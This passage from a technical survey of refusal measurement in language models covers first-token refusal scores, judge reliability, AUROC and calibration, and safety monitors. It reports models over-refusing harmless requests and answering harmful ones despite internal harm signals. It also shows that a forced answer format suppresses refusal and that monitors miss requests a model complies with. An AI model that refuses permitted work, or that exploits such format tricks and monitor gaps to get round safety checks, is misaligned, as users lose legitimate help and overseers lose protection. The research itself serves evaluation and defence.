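The first sum on the right is the probability of answers that start with a refusal word, and the second is the probability of refusals that start some other way. For the prescription, the error is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, which is small partly because the two mistakes nearly cancel. For the review, it is 0.42 − 0.04 = 0.38. A list of longer openings, such as the one in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, reduces the first mistake because few replies that start with "I cannot" go on to help. But it increases the second because any refusal that starts differently counts as an answer.

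A researcher can estimate the missing factor by starting the model's reply with "I" and sampling the rest. The model predicts each token from the text before it, so this gives the same distribution as sampling full replies and keeping those that start with "I". With 50 continuations and a true rate of 90 percent, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. The method is most useful for openings that rarely appear in ordinary samples. Both factors depend on the temperature, so the researcher has to use the same temperature for each.

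### How many replies to sample

A single reply per prompt can give the wrong label. Larsen compared labels from single Llama 3.1 8B replies with labels based on many replies to the same prompt. The two labels agreed 98.7 percent of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one reply per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, and more than three at higher temperatures, where three replies reach only about 95 percent agreement. A label that pools replies from several temperatures needs ten replies.

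These numbers of replies are enough to find a prompt's usual label, but estimating its probability of refusal takes more. If the true probability is 58 percent, ten replies give an estimate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. That is too imprecise to check the score for one prompt, but ten replies to each of several hundred prompts are enough to check whether the scores are accurate on average.

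The choice of test prompts also matters. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of 112 prompts that a keyword search classed as copyright requests, 89.3 percent were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test set of obviously dangerous requests will contain few cases like the café review, where the same opening can lead to either refusal or compliance.

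For the same reason, it helps to keep the number of refusals per prompt instead of reducing it to yes or no. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, which gave the figures for how selective "I" is, grouped its prompts by how many of Llama-3.1-8B's ten replies were refusals: none, one to five, or six or more. The tuned-lens probability of "I" was clearly higher for the prompts the model refused most often than for those it never refused.

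### Checking the judge against people

Most researchers with thousands of replies to label use a judge model, whose errors then affect the test's results. Howard and colleagues used three judge models and took the majority vote. To check this panel, three members of the team independently labelled 50 replies, half of which the panel had labelled as refusals. The panel matched the majority of the three people on 45 replies, or 90 percent. Pairs of people agreed on 82 to 90 percent of the replies, so the panel did about as well as another person would have.

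In all five disagreements, the panel saw a refusal where most of the people did not, so most of them rejected one in five of the panel's refusals. Two of the five replies declined requests about fictional things, Sherlock Holmes's medical records and the GPS coordinates of Wonderland. Under the team's guidelines, a reply that reports a request to be impossible isn't a refusal. Fifty replies are too few to measure the panel's error rate precisely, but the direction of the errors suggests that the panel overcounts refusals somewhat.

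Raw agreement can look high when nearly all replies have the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if both judges gave out their labels at random, each at its usual rate. For the panel and the people, $p_o$ is 0.90 and $p_e$ is 0.50, which gives 0.80. Larsen compared two judge models that agreed on almost as many replies, 89.1 percent, but their kappa was only 0.62. The formula implies that they would have agreed on about 71 percent by chance, because most of the replies were refusals.

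The choice of judge can change the results noticeably. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 32 percent of prompts got more than one label across Llama 3.1 8B's replies, compared with 27.3 percent when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge.

Some kinds of prompt are harder to label than others. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested WildGuard, one of the three judges on Howard's panel, on replies to XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. WildGuard agreed with the majority of three annotators on 89.5 percent of the replies. The paper concludes that WildGuard is at least as consistent with people as they are with each other, though pairs of annotators agreed slightly more often, on 89.7 to 95.3 percent.

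In a simple phrase search, the position of the match helps show whether a response is a refusal. In the audit in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, all 54 responses that began with a refusal phrase were refusals. The four false alarms were among the 13 responses in which the phrase came later, inside a substantive answer. The audit covered only flagged responses, so it can't show how many refusals the search missed.

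### Testing the score on new prompts

The next step is to choose a threshold on one set of prompts and test it on another. All replies to a prompt should stay in the same set, and so should near-copies of the prompt. Howard and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to find typical refusal openings, 500 to check them, and 2,000 more for testing. They kept an opening only if at least 98 percent of the replies starting with it were refusals in the first set, and also in the second set if it occurred there.

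Howard and colleagues also wanted their classifier of internal vectors to catch refusals that the list of openings had missed, again with 98 percent precision. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the 309 replies available for setting this threshold were refusals. No threshold reached that precision, so they did not use the classifier to catch missed refusals for Llama.

A report of accuracy on the test set should include the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. Habibi and colleagues did this for the regression that predicts their "I can't" score. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the regression classified 69.6 percent of the held-out prompts correctly, but guessing "answered" every time would have been right for 68.0 percent. On a set with equal numbers of refused and answered prompts, all of them harmful, its accuracy was 63.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for always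 guessing one outcome.

The AUROC, the share of comparisons in which a refused prompt outscores an answered one, needs no threshold:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_R\,n_C}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{refused}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{answered}}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the score, $n_R$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of refused and answered prompts, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose three refused prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three answered prompts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The refused prompt scores higher in seven of the nine pairs of refused and answered prompts, so the AUROC is 0.78.

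The AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Dividing them all by a million would leave it unchanged, so a high AUROC doesn't mean the scores can be used as probabilities. The AUROC also varies with the choice of prompts. A test set of clearly dangerous and clearly harmless requests can give a high AUROC even if the score fails on every borderline request.

Calibration concerns the values themselves. If a score is calibrated, about 60 percent of the replies to prompts that score 0.6 are refusals. To check this, one sorts the prompts into bins by score and compares each bin's average score $\bar s_b$ with its observed refusal rate $\bar r_b$. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of prompts $n_b$ in each bin out of $N$ in total:

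$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar s_b-\bar r_b\big|$$

The two invented prompts fall into the same bin, which has an average score of 0.6 and an average refusal rate of 0.40, a gap of 0.20. The researcher could remove the gap by reporting 0.40 whenever the score is 0.6. The score would then be calibrated, but it would still be 0.18 too low for the prescription prompt and 0.18 too high for the review prompt. A report therefore needs both calibration, to check whether the scores match the average refusal rates, and the AUROC, to measure how well the scores separate the prompts.

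Finally, evaluators should break down the errors by type of refusal. A score that detects every "I can't" and misses every deflection might still be right 90 percent of the time if deflections are rare in the test set, but it could then fail in an application where they are common.

### Testing "I can't" on Llama 3.2 3B

Habibi and colleagues checked the log-probability of "I can't", combining the spellings with straight and curly apostrophes, against Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's complete replies to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful. A language model and human reviewers labelled the replies under a shared rubric with four types of refusal, including redirection and partial refusal, and five types of compliance. On 100 replies, agreement between the human and model labels had a kappa of 0.934. Llama refused 3,516 prompts, including 62.7 percent of the harmful ones and 1.2 percent of the harmless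 ones.

About 88 percent of the refusals use the phrase, and roughly 420 use some other wording. On a balanced sample the AUROC was 0.764, so a refused prompt scored higher than an answered one about three times in four. The score is useful for comparing large groups of prompts but is weak evidence about any single prompt.

The missing 12 percent can't fully explain that figure. Suppose that every refusal with "I can't" scored above every answered prompt, and that every other refusal scored below every answered prompt. If the balanced sample had the same mix of wordings, the AUROC would still be 0.88. Some answered prompts must therefore have scored higher than refusals that use the phrase. One cause could be replies such as "I can't give legal advice, but here is how a lease usually works", since the rubric has a category for compliance with a disclaimer. Another could be refusals that use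 the phrase only after a few sentences, because a score for the opening words would miss it.

In a later experiment, Habibi and colleagues compared the raw probability of "I can't", their proxy for refusal, with how often a judge model found refusals in the replies, before and after further training. For the original model, the probability averaged 63.1 percent over 2,500 harmful prompts, while the judge found refusals in 74 of 100 replies to harmful prompts. After training on 200 examples, the two figures were 98.3 and 97 percent. These figures are probably so close because the team had worded the training refusals to match the proxy, so the proxy may work less well for the original model.

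The average of 63.1 percent is very close to the 62.7 percent refusal rate in the main dataset. This does not show that the scores are well calibrated, because averages can match even when many individual scores are wrong, and an AUROC of 0.764 suggests that many are. The 63.1 percent average is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that refusal log-probabilities are low even for prompts the model refuses. That statement is based on the regression's very low thresholds, and the regression may be on the wrong scale.

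### Detecting stock replies from the first token

*Do Stop Me Now* reports much better results from a single token. Its method aims to save computation by recognising stock replies, such as refusals and greetings, before the model generates them. It uses the log-probabilities of all possible first tokens instead of a word list. A simple classifier finds the three labelled chats with the most similar first-token log-probabilities and gives the new chat the label most of them have.

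The dataset has about 3,000 chats in four classes: refusals, replies to thanks, replies to greetings, and ordinary conversation. Accuracy ranged from 97.4 to 99.8 percent across seven models. It was lowest for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which return only the top 20 tokens. Accuracy was 99.5 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, the model that Habibi and colleagues tested.

The two results for Llama measure different things. *Do Stop Me Now* counted a chat as a refusal if its last message came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and counted most other chats as ordinary conversation. It didn't label the tested models' replies, so if a model answered one of the harmful requests, the correct label was still "refusal". The accuracy therefore measures how well the first-token scores identify the kind of prompt, which is easier than predicting how the model will respond.

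Repeated prompts may have made the task even easier. Many harmful requests occur twice in the dataset, once alone and once after an innocent exchange. The researchers divided the chats into five parts, with the same class proportions in each, and tested the classifier on each part in turn. Unless they also kept both versions of a request in the same part, the classifier could often recognize a test request from its copy in the training data.

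Two observations suggest that the scores also reflect the reply. The researchers removed part of some ordinary requests, leaving messages such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence to translate. Many of these scored close to the refusals, because the models tended to reply that they couldn't help without the missing text. The first-token scores for a Black Forest cake recipe request also moved towards the refusals when the system prompt forbade the recipe, although the user's message was the same. Both results fit the idea that an opening such as "I can't" looks similar whatever the reason for it. So even a classifier that detected every refusal might not distinguish a safety refusal from a request for more information.

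### Refusals that known openings miss

Howard and colleagues' behavioural results show more directly what a list of openings misses. They tested seven models of up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse, and limited replies to 128 tokens. Their method, refusal-gated decoding, aims to preserve a model's refusals at high temperatures. It first generates a greedy reply, comparing it with a list of refusal openings after each token. If the reply still fits the list when it ends, the user gets that reply. If it stops fitting, the software discards it and samples a new one at the high temperature.

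The seven models refused 8,512 times under greedy decoding, and the list missed 715 of these refusals at least once. Two language models classified the missed refusals by how they begin. The table shows results for four of the seven models and the total.

| Missed refusals | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Llama-3.1-8B | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy refusals | 1,107 | 1,275 | 1,310 | 1,110 | 8,512 |
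| Missed by the list | 225 | 127 | 107 | 28 | 715 |
| Deflection | 134 | 11 | 46 | 1 | 263 |
| Pushback | 72 | 49 | 11 | 5 | 188 |
| Explicit refusal in other words | 10 | 52 | 36 | 12 | 181 |
| Compliant opening, later decline | 1 | 0 | 11 | 6 | 31 |
| Compliant opening, no explicit decline | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Greedy reply changed between runs | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

The list missed 20 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals but only 2.5 percent of Llama's. This is surprising because Qwen2.5-7B's refusals in the logit-lens reading all began the same way. On the larger set of prompts, the model also deflected and pushed back. An opening shared by every refusal on 100 harmful prompts may be far less common on other prompts.

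A longer list could catch explicit refusals such as "No, I cannot", which Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 sometimes use. Deflections and pushback are harder to catch, since "It is important to" can open a refusal or ordinary advice. Some of them may not be refusals, because the panel labelled them, and people disagreed with one in five of the panel's refusal labels in the small check.

Howard and colleagues also tried using token probabilities to catch more refusals from Llama. When the greedy token doesn't fit any known refusal opening, the software checks the other likely tokens. If those that do fit have a combined probability of at least 5 percent, it writes the most likely of them and continues from there. At temperature 2, this raised the share of greedy refusals preserved on one benchmark from 98.5 to 99.3 percent. On another, the share of prompts that the model handled as the benchmark intended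 fell from 89.4 to 84.0 percent. When a refusal word has a probability of 5 percent, the model is often much more likely to answer normally, and writing that word into the reply can turn the answer into a refusal.

### Wording at higher temperatures

Temperature can change the way a model refuses much more than it changes how often the model refuses. Howard and colleagues took the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refuses under greedy decoding and sorted 10,190 sampled replies to them at each temperature.

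| Sampled reply | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a known opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal with another typical phrase near the start | 12.9% | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Acknowledgement, then decline | 3.7% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Refusal that only the panel recognised | 6.5% | 9.2% | 18.5% |
| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

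Refusals with a known opening fell by 25 points between temperatures 1 and 2. The four types of refusal together fell by only about 3 points, from 95.6 to 92.5 percent. Someone who counted only known openings would conclude that the model had stopped refusing about a quarter of these requests, when it had mostly changed its wording.

In the decomposition, probability moved from the stock openings to others that also led to refusals. At temperature 2, 52.7 percent of the replies weren't refusals with a known opening, but 86 percent of those still refused. For the invented prompts, the figure for other openings was 10 percent. The real figure is much higher because the test includes only prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding, and it would be lower for a mixture of requests.

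A proxy validated at temperature 1 therefore needs another check at temperature 2. The sorting rules are also limited because they look for fixed phrases in the first 220 characters. The last type of refusal consists of whatever the other rules missed, so its growth from 6.5 to 18.5 percent may include replies that people wouldn't call refusals.

### Replies that offer help and then decline

Of the 8,512 greedy refusals, 31 (0.36 percent) began by offering help or starting on the task and later declined explicitly. Howard and colleagues call these comply-then-refuse responses. In a recurring version, the Gemma models offer to help with the request, mention safety guidelines, and then write "I cannot create content that" followed by the reason. The two language models that classified the replies agreed on this category in 99.3 percent of cases, and one of the researchers settled the disagreements.

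The refusal began after a median of 22 tokens, and within 64 tokens in 30 of the 31 replies. In 29 replies it came before any of the requested content, and in the other two it came after part of that content.

A first-token score can misclassify these responses in either direction. "I can help you with that, but" starts with "I", so a proxy based on "I" would correctly count it as a refusal, but only by accident. A score for "I can't" would miss it, and so would any score that treats "Sure" as a sign of compliance. Adding "I can help" to the list of refusal openings wouldn't fix this, because many real answers start the same way.

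The classifier that reads the internal vector before the reply begins detected 5 of the 31 refusals. It was switched off for Llama, which produced 6 of them, so it could have detected at most 25. Its threshold was strict, and some of the 20 it missed may have scored just below it.

The overall rate of 0.36 percent depends heavily on which models are in the study, so it may not apply to others. The smallest Gemma model produced 13 of the 31 cases, about 1 percent of its refusals, and Gemma-4-E4B produced 11. Qwen2.5-7B had one, and three of the seven models had none in a combined 3,672 refusals. A model trained to open every reply with a friendly offer could have a much higher rate.

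Longer answers could raise the rate too. With a limit of 128 tokens, a reply that would start to decline at token 200 is cut off first, and the panel would probably label it as an answer. Such a case would be missing from the 31 and from the 8,512. The median of 22 tokens also describes only declines that start within the limit. Late declines are probably rare for these prompts, since only one of the 31 began after token 64. But the prompts were short, direct requests, and a model writing a ten-page report or a long program has many more opportunities to reach a part it won't write.

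The 31 cases also come from greedy decoding with thinking turned off. When Howard and colleagues sampled replies to the same 31 prompts at temperature 2, 104 of 310 were coherent non-refusals, and the panel judged 31 of the replies harmful. To measure the rate for another model or a longer task, one has to let each reply run to its end, at the temperature users will get, and record where each refusal begins.

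## Separating refusal from harm recognition and answer format

A low refusal score may mean that the model hasn't recognised any harm in the request, or that it has recognised the harm but is about to answer anyway. The prompt may also demand a format in which a refusal word can't come first. If the café owner adds "Start with the number of stars" to the request for a fake review, the first token will probably be a number, and "I" will score low even if the model would otherwise have refused.

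Complete replies can be ambiguous too. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) studies models that process both images and text. For each reply to an openly harmful request, a judge model assesses separately whether the reply shows awareness of the specific hazard and whether it withholds the requested help, giving four possible outcomes.

| | The reply refuses | The reply answers |
|---|---|---|
| It shows awareness of the hazard | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
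| It shows no awareness of the hazard | Blind refusal | Answer that misses the hazard |

A bare "I can't help with that" is a blind refusal because it doesn't identify the problem. The model may still have represented the hazard internally, so these labels describe only the reply. A refusal score is even more limited, since at best it distinguishes the table's two columns but not its rows.

### The same questions in two formats

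*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* shows how strongly the answer format can affect a refusal score. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on two versions of 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge. The multiple-choice version gave four options and a system prompt telling the model to output only the letter of the correct one. The open version removed the options, and its system prompt asked for an accurate answer. The team reworded 830 of the open questions so they would make sense without the options, for example by changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes".

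For open questions, the team measured refusal by searching the sampled replies for refusal phrases. For multiple choice, it counted a refusal whenever the top-ranked token at the answer position was anything other than A, B, C or D.

The models almost never refused a multiple-choice question, even when Llama had refused the same question in most open replies. Llama also chose the correct option about as often for questions it usually refused as for those it never refused. A good multiple-choice score therefore shows that a model has the hazardous knowledge, but not whether it would refuse to explain it. The single-token measure would miss an objection written after the letter, but such objections are unlikely because the models were told to write only the letter.

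The team then followed the scores through the layers at the last prompt token, using a separate tuned lens for each format.

| Reading | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Open question: refusal proxy rises | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |
| Multiple choice: correct letter rises | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| Multiple choice: refusal proxy | Near zero throughout | Near zero throughout |

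In the open format, the proxy ("I" for Llama, "I" or "As" for Qwen) rose gradually and ended higher for questions the model tended to refuse. In multiple choice, the curves for refused and never-refused questions were indistinguishable. Both patterns appeared in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, although the models refused questions in some subjects much more often than in others.

Using a separate lens for each format complicates the comparison. A lens trained on multiple-choice prompts, which nearly always lead to a letter, will learn to favour letters whatever the question contains, so part of the flat refusal curve may come from the lens. Reading the multiple-choice prompts with the open-question lens would show how large this effect is. Plotting log-odds instead of probabilities would also reveal any small rise in refusal.

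A measurement that doesn't use a lens supports the result for Llama. The refusal direction is the average difference between the model's internal vectors for refused and answered requests. At layer 11, the vectors for questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity to this direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in the open format and about 0.035 in multiple choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. The format therefore seems to change the internal state several layers before the answer letter becomes likely. In Qwen the difference was much smaller, and the comparison covered only 67 questions because Qwen seldom refused.

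### The instruction to write one letter

The two versions differed in several ways, so the team tested the parts of the multiple-choice prompt separately, using 154 questions that Llama usually refused in the open format and answered correctly in multiple choice. With only the question, the four options and the cue "Answer:", the probability of "I" was about 0.5. Adding a sentence that introduced the task as multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the instruction to respond with just a letter lowered the probability of "I" to about 0.05 and raised that of the correct letter to about 0.75.

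Moving the instruction between the system prompt and the user's message made no measurable difference, and three wordings gave similar results. Qwen showed the same pattern on 40 questions. The options alone therefore don't prevent a refusal, and most of the drop comes from the instruction about how to answer.

Other instructions that fix the opening of a reply, such as a demand for "yes" or "no" or for a computer-readable format that begins with a bracket, could have a similar effect. The study tested only letters, so the size of the effect for these instructions is unknown. An easy check is to compare the refusal score with and without the instruction. If the score for "I" rises from 5 percent to 50 percent when the café owner no longer asks for the number of stars first, the format caused the low score.

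### Removing the heads that favour letters

The researchers propose that choosing a letter suppresses the process that would otherwise lead to refusal. But the refusal proxy could also drop simply because the letters have replaced refusal tokens as likely first tokens. To test their explanation, the researchers removed some of the model's attention heads. Each layer has several of these heads, which work in parallel and each add a vector to the residual stream.

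The team ranked the heads by how much they directly raise the scores of the four letters:

$$g(\ell,j)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{y\in\{A,B,C,D\}} W_U[y]^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}\big(o_j^{(\ell)}(x)\big)$$

Here $o_j^{(\ell)}(x)$ is what head $j$ in layer $\ell$ adds for question $x$, $W_U[y]$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for letter $y$, and $D$ is a set of questions the model answered correctly. This applies the logit lens to one head's contribution instead of the whole vector. The team then removed the top ten heads on new questions by setting their outputs to zero or replacing them with the average output on open questions that the model never refused.

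On questions that Llama usually refused in the open format, removing the heads that favour letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to between 0.64 and 0.65. It also raised the probability of "I" from 0.007–0.008 to about 0.05. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers changed very little, so the effect was specific to the heads that favour letters.

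The refusal proxy came back only in part, and the model still nearly always preferred a letter. The rise also has a simpler explanation than restored refusal. We can compare "I" with the correct letter by taking the log-odds between them, using the midpoints of the reported ranges:

$$\log\frac{0.0075}{0.77}\approx-4.6 \qquad\qquad \log\frac{0.05}{0.645}\approx-2.6$$

The gap between the logits of the letter and "I" shrank by about 2. That would happen if the letter's logit fell by 2 and the logit of "I" stayed the same, and the team had chosen the heads because they raise the logits of letters. The comparison with random heads can't rule this out, since those heads weren't chosen for that reason. A better test would be to plot the logit of "I" minus that of a neutral word such as "The". If that difference also rose, something more specific to "I" would have changed.

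The removed heads may mainly strengthen an answer already selected in earlier layers. They are in about layers 24 to 31, whereas the tuned lens shows the correct letter becoming likely at layers 15 to 18.

In Qwen3-8B, the removal did not displace the letter, and the refusal proxy stayed near zero. The same happened when the instruction to output a letter was in the system prompt. The explanation for the format instruction's effect is therefore much less well established than the effect itself. The causal evidence is limited to one model and some ways of writing the prompt. It also concerns only the probability of the first token, so the study doesn't show that the altered model would have gone on to refuse.

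### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Even when the answer format allows a refusal, a refusal score doesn't show whether the model recognised the harm. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. Harmfulness is clearest at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal at the template tokens that follow. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal, weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal often stayed high. The refusal signal can also be strong when the harmfulness signal is weak, as with the wrongly refused harmless requests described earlier.

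For the café owner's request, one would therefore look for signs of fakery at the end of the owner's message and signs of refusal at the decision point. A reading at the decision point alone is likely to mix the two.

The J-lens readings in *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) have this problem. The team took the top 100 words at every layer just before the reply and counted how many were on a list of 170 safety words. It did this for 313 harmful prompts and 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words, then calculated an AUROC to measure how well the count separates the two sets. The team also generated replies, used a grader to check them for harmful content, and searched for refusal phrases at the start of each reply.

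| Model | AUROC of safety words | Harmful prompts: harmful answers | Harmful prompts: refusals | Harmless prompts: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% | 95.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% | 38.3% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B with the refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

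Gemma and Qwen3-8B have almost the same AUROC, but Gemma refuses both kinds of prompt far more often. The safety words therefore don't determine how readily a model refuses.

Prosvirnin and colleagues interpret the low AUROC in the last row as a loss of danger recognition. But their list combines words for refusal with words for risk and illegality. Removing the refusal direction could therefore lower the combined count by reducing only the refusal words, even if the model still recognizes danger as well as before. Distinguishing these explanations would require a separate list for each kind of word.

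The model with extra safety training always responds to harmful prompts by calling the request illegal and then suggesting something else. The phrase search misses that opening and so counts no refusals, while the grader may label a long, safe alternative as harmful help. The model seems to recognise danger, with an AUROC of 0.976, but neither the phrase search's 0 percent nor the grader's 34.5 percent is reliable enough to show that recognition failed to stop a harmful answer.

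An AUROC for a whole set of prompts also can't show that the model both recognised a particular prompt as harmful and answered it. In Qwen3-1.7B, the 20.4 percent of prompts that got harmful answers could be the ones whose internal readings had the fewest safety words. Settling this requires comparing the internal reading with the reply for each prompt.

### Prompts marked as dangerous and answered anyway

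Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, compared harm recognition with refusal in FlexiDepth, a version of Llama 3 8B that saves computation by skipping some of its later layers. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the vector at the last input token. The layer 16 classifier had an AUROC of 0.946 on new prompts. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though the layer 20 classifier labeled the prompt harmful.

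So in 31 percent of cases, the model contained information that the request was harmful but still answered. The refusal score at the decision point might well have been low for these prompts, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the model lacked this information.

The 31 percent probably overstates the problem for ordinary models. In another test by Li and Harris, FlexiDepth, which skips layers, gave harmful answers to 41.67 percent of a set of difficult prompts, compared with 8.33 percent for the original Llama. Skipping layers may interrupt the steps that normally lead from recognizing harm to refusing.

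To investigate those steps, the researchers changed whether a single later layer ran while the model processed the prompt. In six combinations of prompt and layer, skipping the layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In a seventh, running a layer that the model would have skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals stayed refusals. A single layer rarely changed the outcome, but when it did, the change couldn't have been predicted from the classifier's reading at an earlier layer.

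In another experiment, the researchers made a harmless request for a tutorial on finding and repairing login vulnerabilities. At layer 16, they replaced the vector at the last input token with one from a request for a tutorial on exploiting them. The reply now began "I am not capable of providing tutorials" but then outlined how developers could repair the flaws. Replacing the vector with a random one of the same length didn't produce this opening. This is a single example, but it shows that an internal state from a harmful request can make a model use the words of a refusal while still helping.

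Another reason to be cautious about the word "recognised" is that a classifier can find information that the model itself makes little use of. Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, trained similar classifiers on ten models of up to 4 billion parameters. The best classifier for each model separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.99, including in raw models not yet trained to refuse. Information about harm is apparently easy to extract from almost any language model. For the 62 prompts, we know that this information was available, but we can't tell from the classifier alone how much the later layers relied on it.

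Refusal can also increase without a matching change in what the J-lens shows. Mosafer trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which raised its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 5 to 96 percent, while the AUROC of safety words in the lens fell from 0.728 to 0.541, barely better than chance. The increase in refusals is clear, but the fall in AUROC is uncertain because it comes from a single training run and appeared in only 105 of 200 trials when Mosafer repeated the scoring with random halves of the word list.

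### Using a refusal score to detect harmful requests

*Toxicity Detection for Free* proposed in 2024 that a refusal score could be used to detect harmful requests, because refusal words score higher on toxic prompts even when the model ends up answering. The method adds almost no computation, since the model computes the first-token scores anyway.

Single refusal words were of limited use for detecting toxic prompts. The study tested Llama 2 on 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts and set each word's threshold so that only 1 percent of harmless prompts would trigger a false alarm. At those thresholds, the score for "I" detected 31 percent of the toxic prompts, "Cannot" 13 percent and "Sorry" 9 percent.

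The actual detector uses every possible first token instead of a few refusal words:

$$\text{score}(x)=b+\sum_t w_t\,u_t(x)$$

where $u_t(x)$ is the log-odds of token $t$, rescaled using the training data. The constant $b$ and the weights $w_t$ come from a logistic regression on prompts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. On a larger test set with 362 toxic prompts, this detected 81.2 percent of them at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, compared with 34.0 percent for "Cannot" alone. With only one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts, the figures were 42.5 and 8.3 percent.

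This was a good result for a method that needs so little compute, and better than the dedicated detector Llama Guard, which found 49.7 percent of toxic prompts at the 1 percent rate. But most of the improvement came from learning which first tokens go with toxic prompts, so the detector isn't really a refusal score any more. The percentages also combine toxic prompts that Llama 2 refused with those it answered. A detector is much more useful for the second group, because flagging a prompt the model would have refused anyway prevents nothing.

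Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested monitors separately on harmful requests that the model refused and those it answered. Karne sampled eight replies from Gemma-4-31B-IT to each of 647 harmful requests and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. Seven monitors were then run on the same requests, with thresholds at which they flagged 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary prompts. Four read the request's text, and the other three read Gemma's internal vectors. The table shows the results for plainly worded requests, of which Gemma refused 576 and answered 71.

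| Monitor | What it reads | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 83% | 35% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 91% | 69% |
| WildGuard | Text | 89% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 78% | 39% |
| Linear classifier | Internal vectors | 84% | 35% |
| Attention-based classifier | Internal vectors | 97% | 68% |
| Latent Guard | Internal vectors | 78% | 28% |

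Every monitor did worse on the answered requests than on the refused ones. Karne also tested other wordings and found a gap with each, though it was sometimes small for gpt-oss-safeguard. The gap is hard to see in an overall figure because refused requests are much more common. For example, the linear classifier flagged 79 percent of all 647 requests but only 35 percent (25 of 71) of those Gemma answered, even though its AUROC for separating harmful from ordinary prompts was 0.98.

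None of these monitors is a first-token refusal score, so the percentages don't apply directly to one. But a refusal score should have the same weakness to a greater degree. If it predicted refusals perfectly, it would flag every request the model refuses and none that it answers. The better a score predicts refusals, the less it helps detect the harmful requests that the model answers.

Even a low probability of refusal might still help with detection. A request with a 10 percent probability stands out if ordinary requests have almost none, and the 2024 detector used this gap. Finding out how useful the gap is would require measuring detection on the answered requests alone, as Karne did.

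Karne's results also bear on whether models recognise the harm in requests they answer, because the requests Gemma answered tended to look less harmful internally than those it refused. Karne measured this at the last token of the instruction. Latent Guard, a method from Zhao and colleagues, uses the same position and compares the vector there with averages for harmful and harmless prompts. In each wording, answered requests averaged 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and refused requests averaged 3.1 to 4.9 above them. Many of the answered requests fell below Latent Guard's threshold of 2.1.

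This can be consistent with the 62 prompts in *SafeDepth*, because recognition comes in degrees and whether a request counts as "recognised" depends on the threshold. By Latent Guard's threshold, Gemma recognised about 20 of the 71 answered requests as harmful but still complied with each at least once. For most of the others, the harm signal was weaker. A low refusal score could come from either situation, so it needs to be read alongside a separate measure of harm.

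### "Sorry" on a question about judo

Refusal words can also appear in a lens reading on a harmless request. Mosafer applied a version of the J-lens to gemma-2-9b-it, the chat model of the Gemma 2 family, and to the raw model behind it. One prompt, from the XSTest benchmark, was a harmless question about choking an opponent in judo. Just before the reply, at layer 36 of 42, the chat model's top words included "Sorry" and "apologizing". The raw model's top words were more typical of the start of an encyclopedic answer.

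For comparison, Mosafer showed a dangerous prompt on which the chat model's top words included "Absolutely" at layer 24 and "Violence" at layer 36. From these words alone, a reader might have guessed that the model would refuse the judo question and answer the dangerous one.

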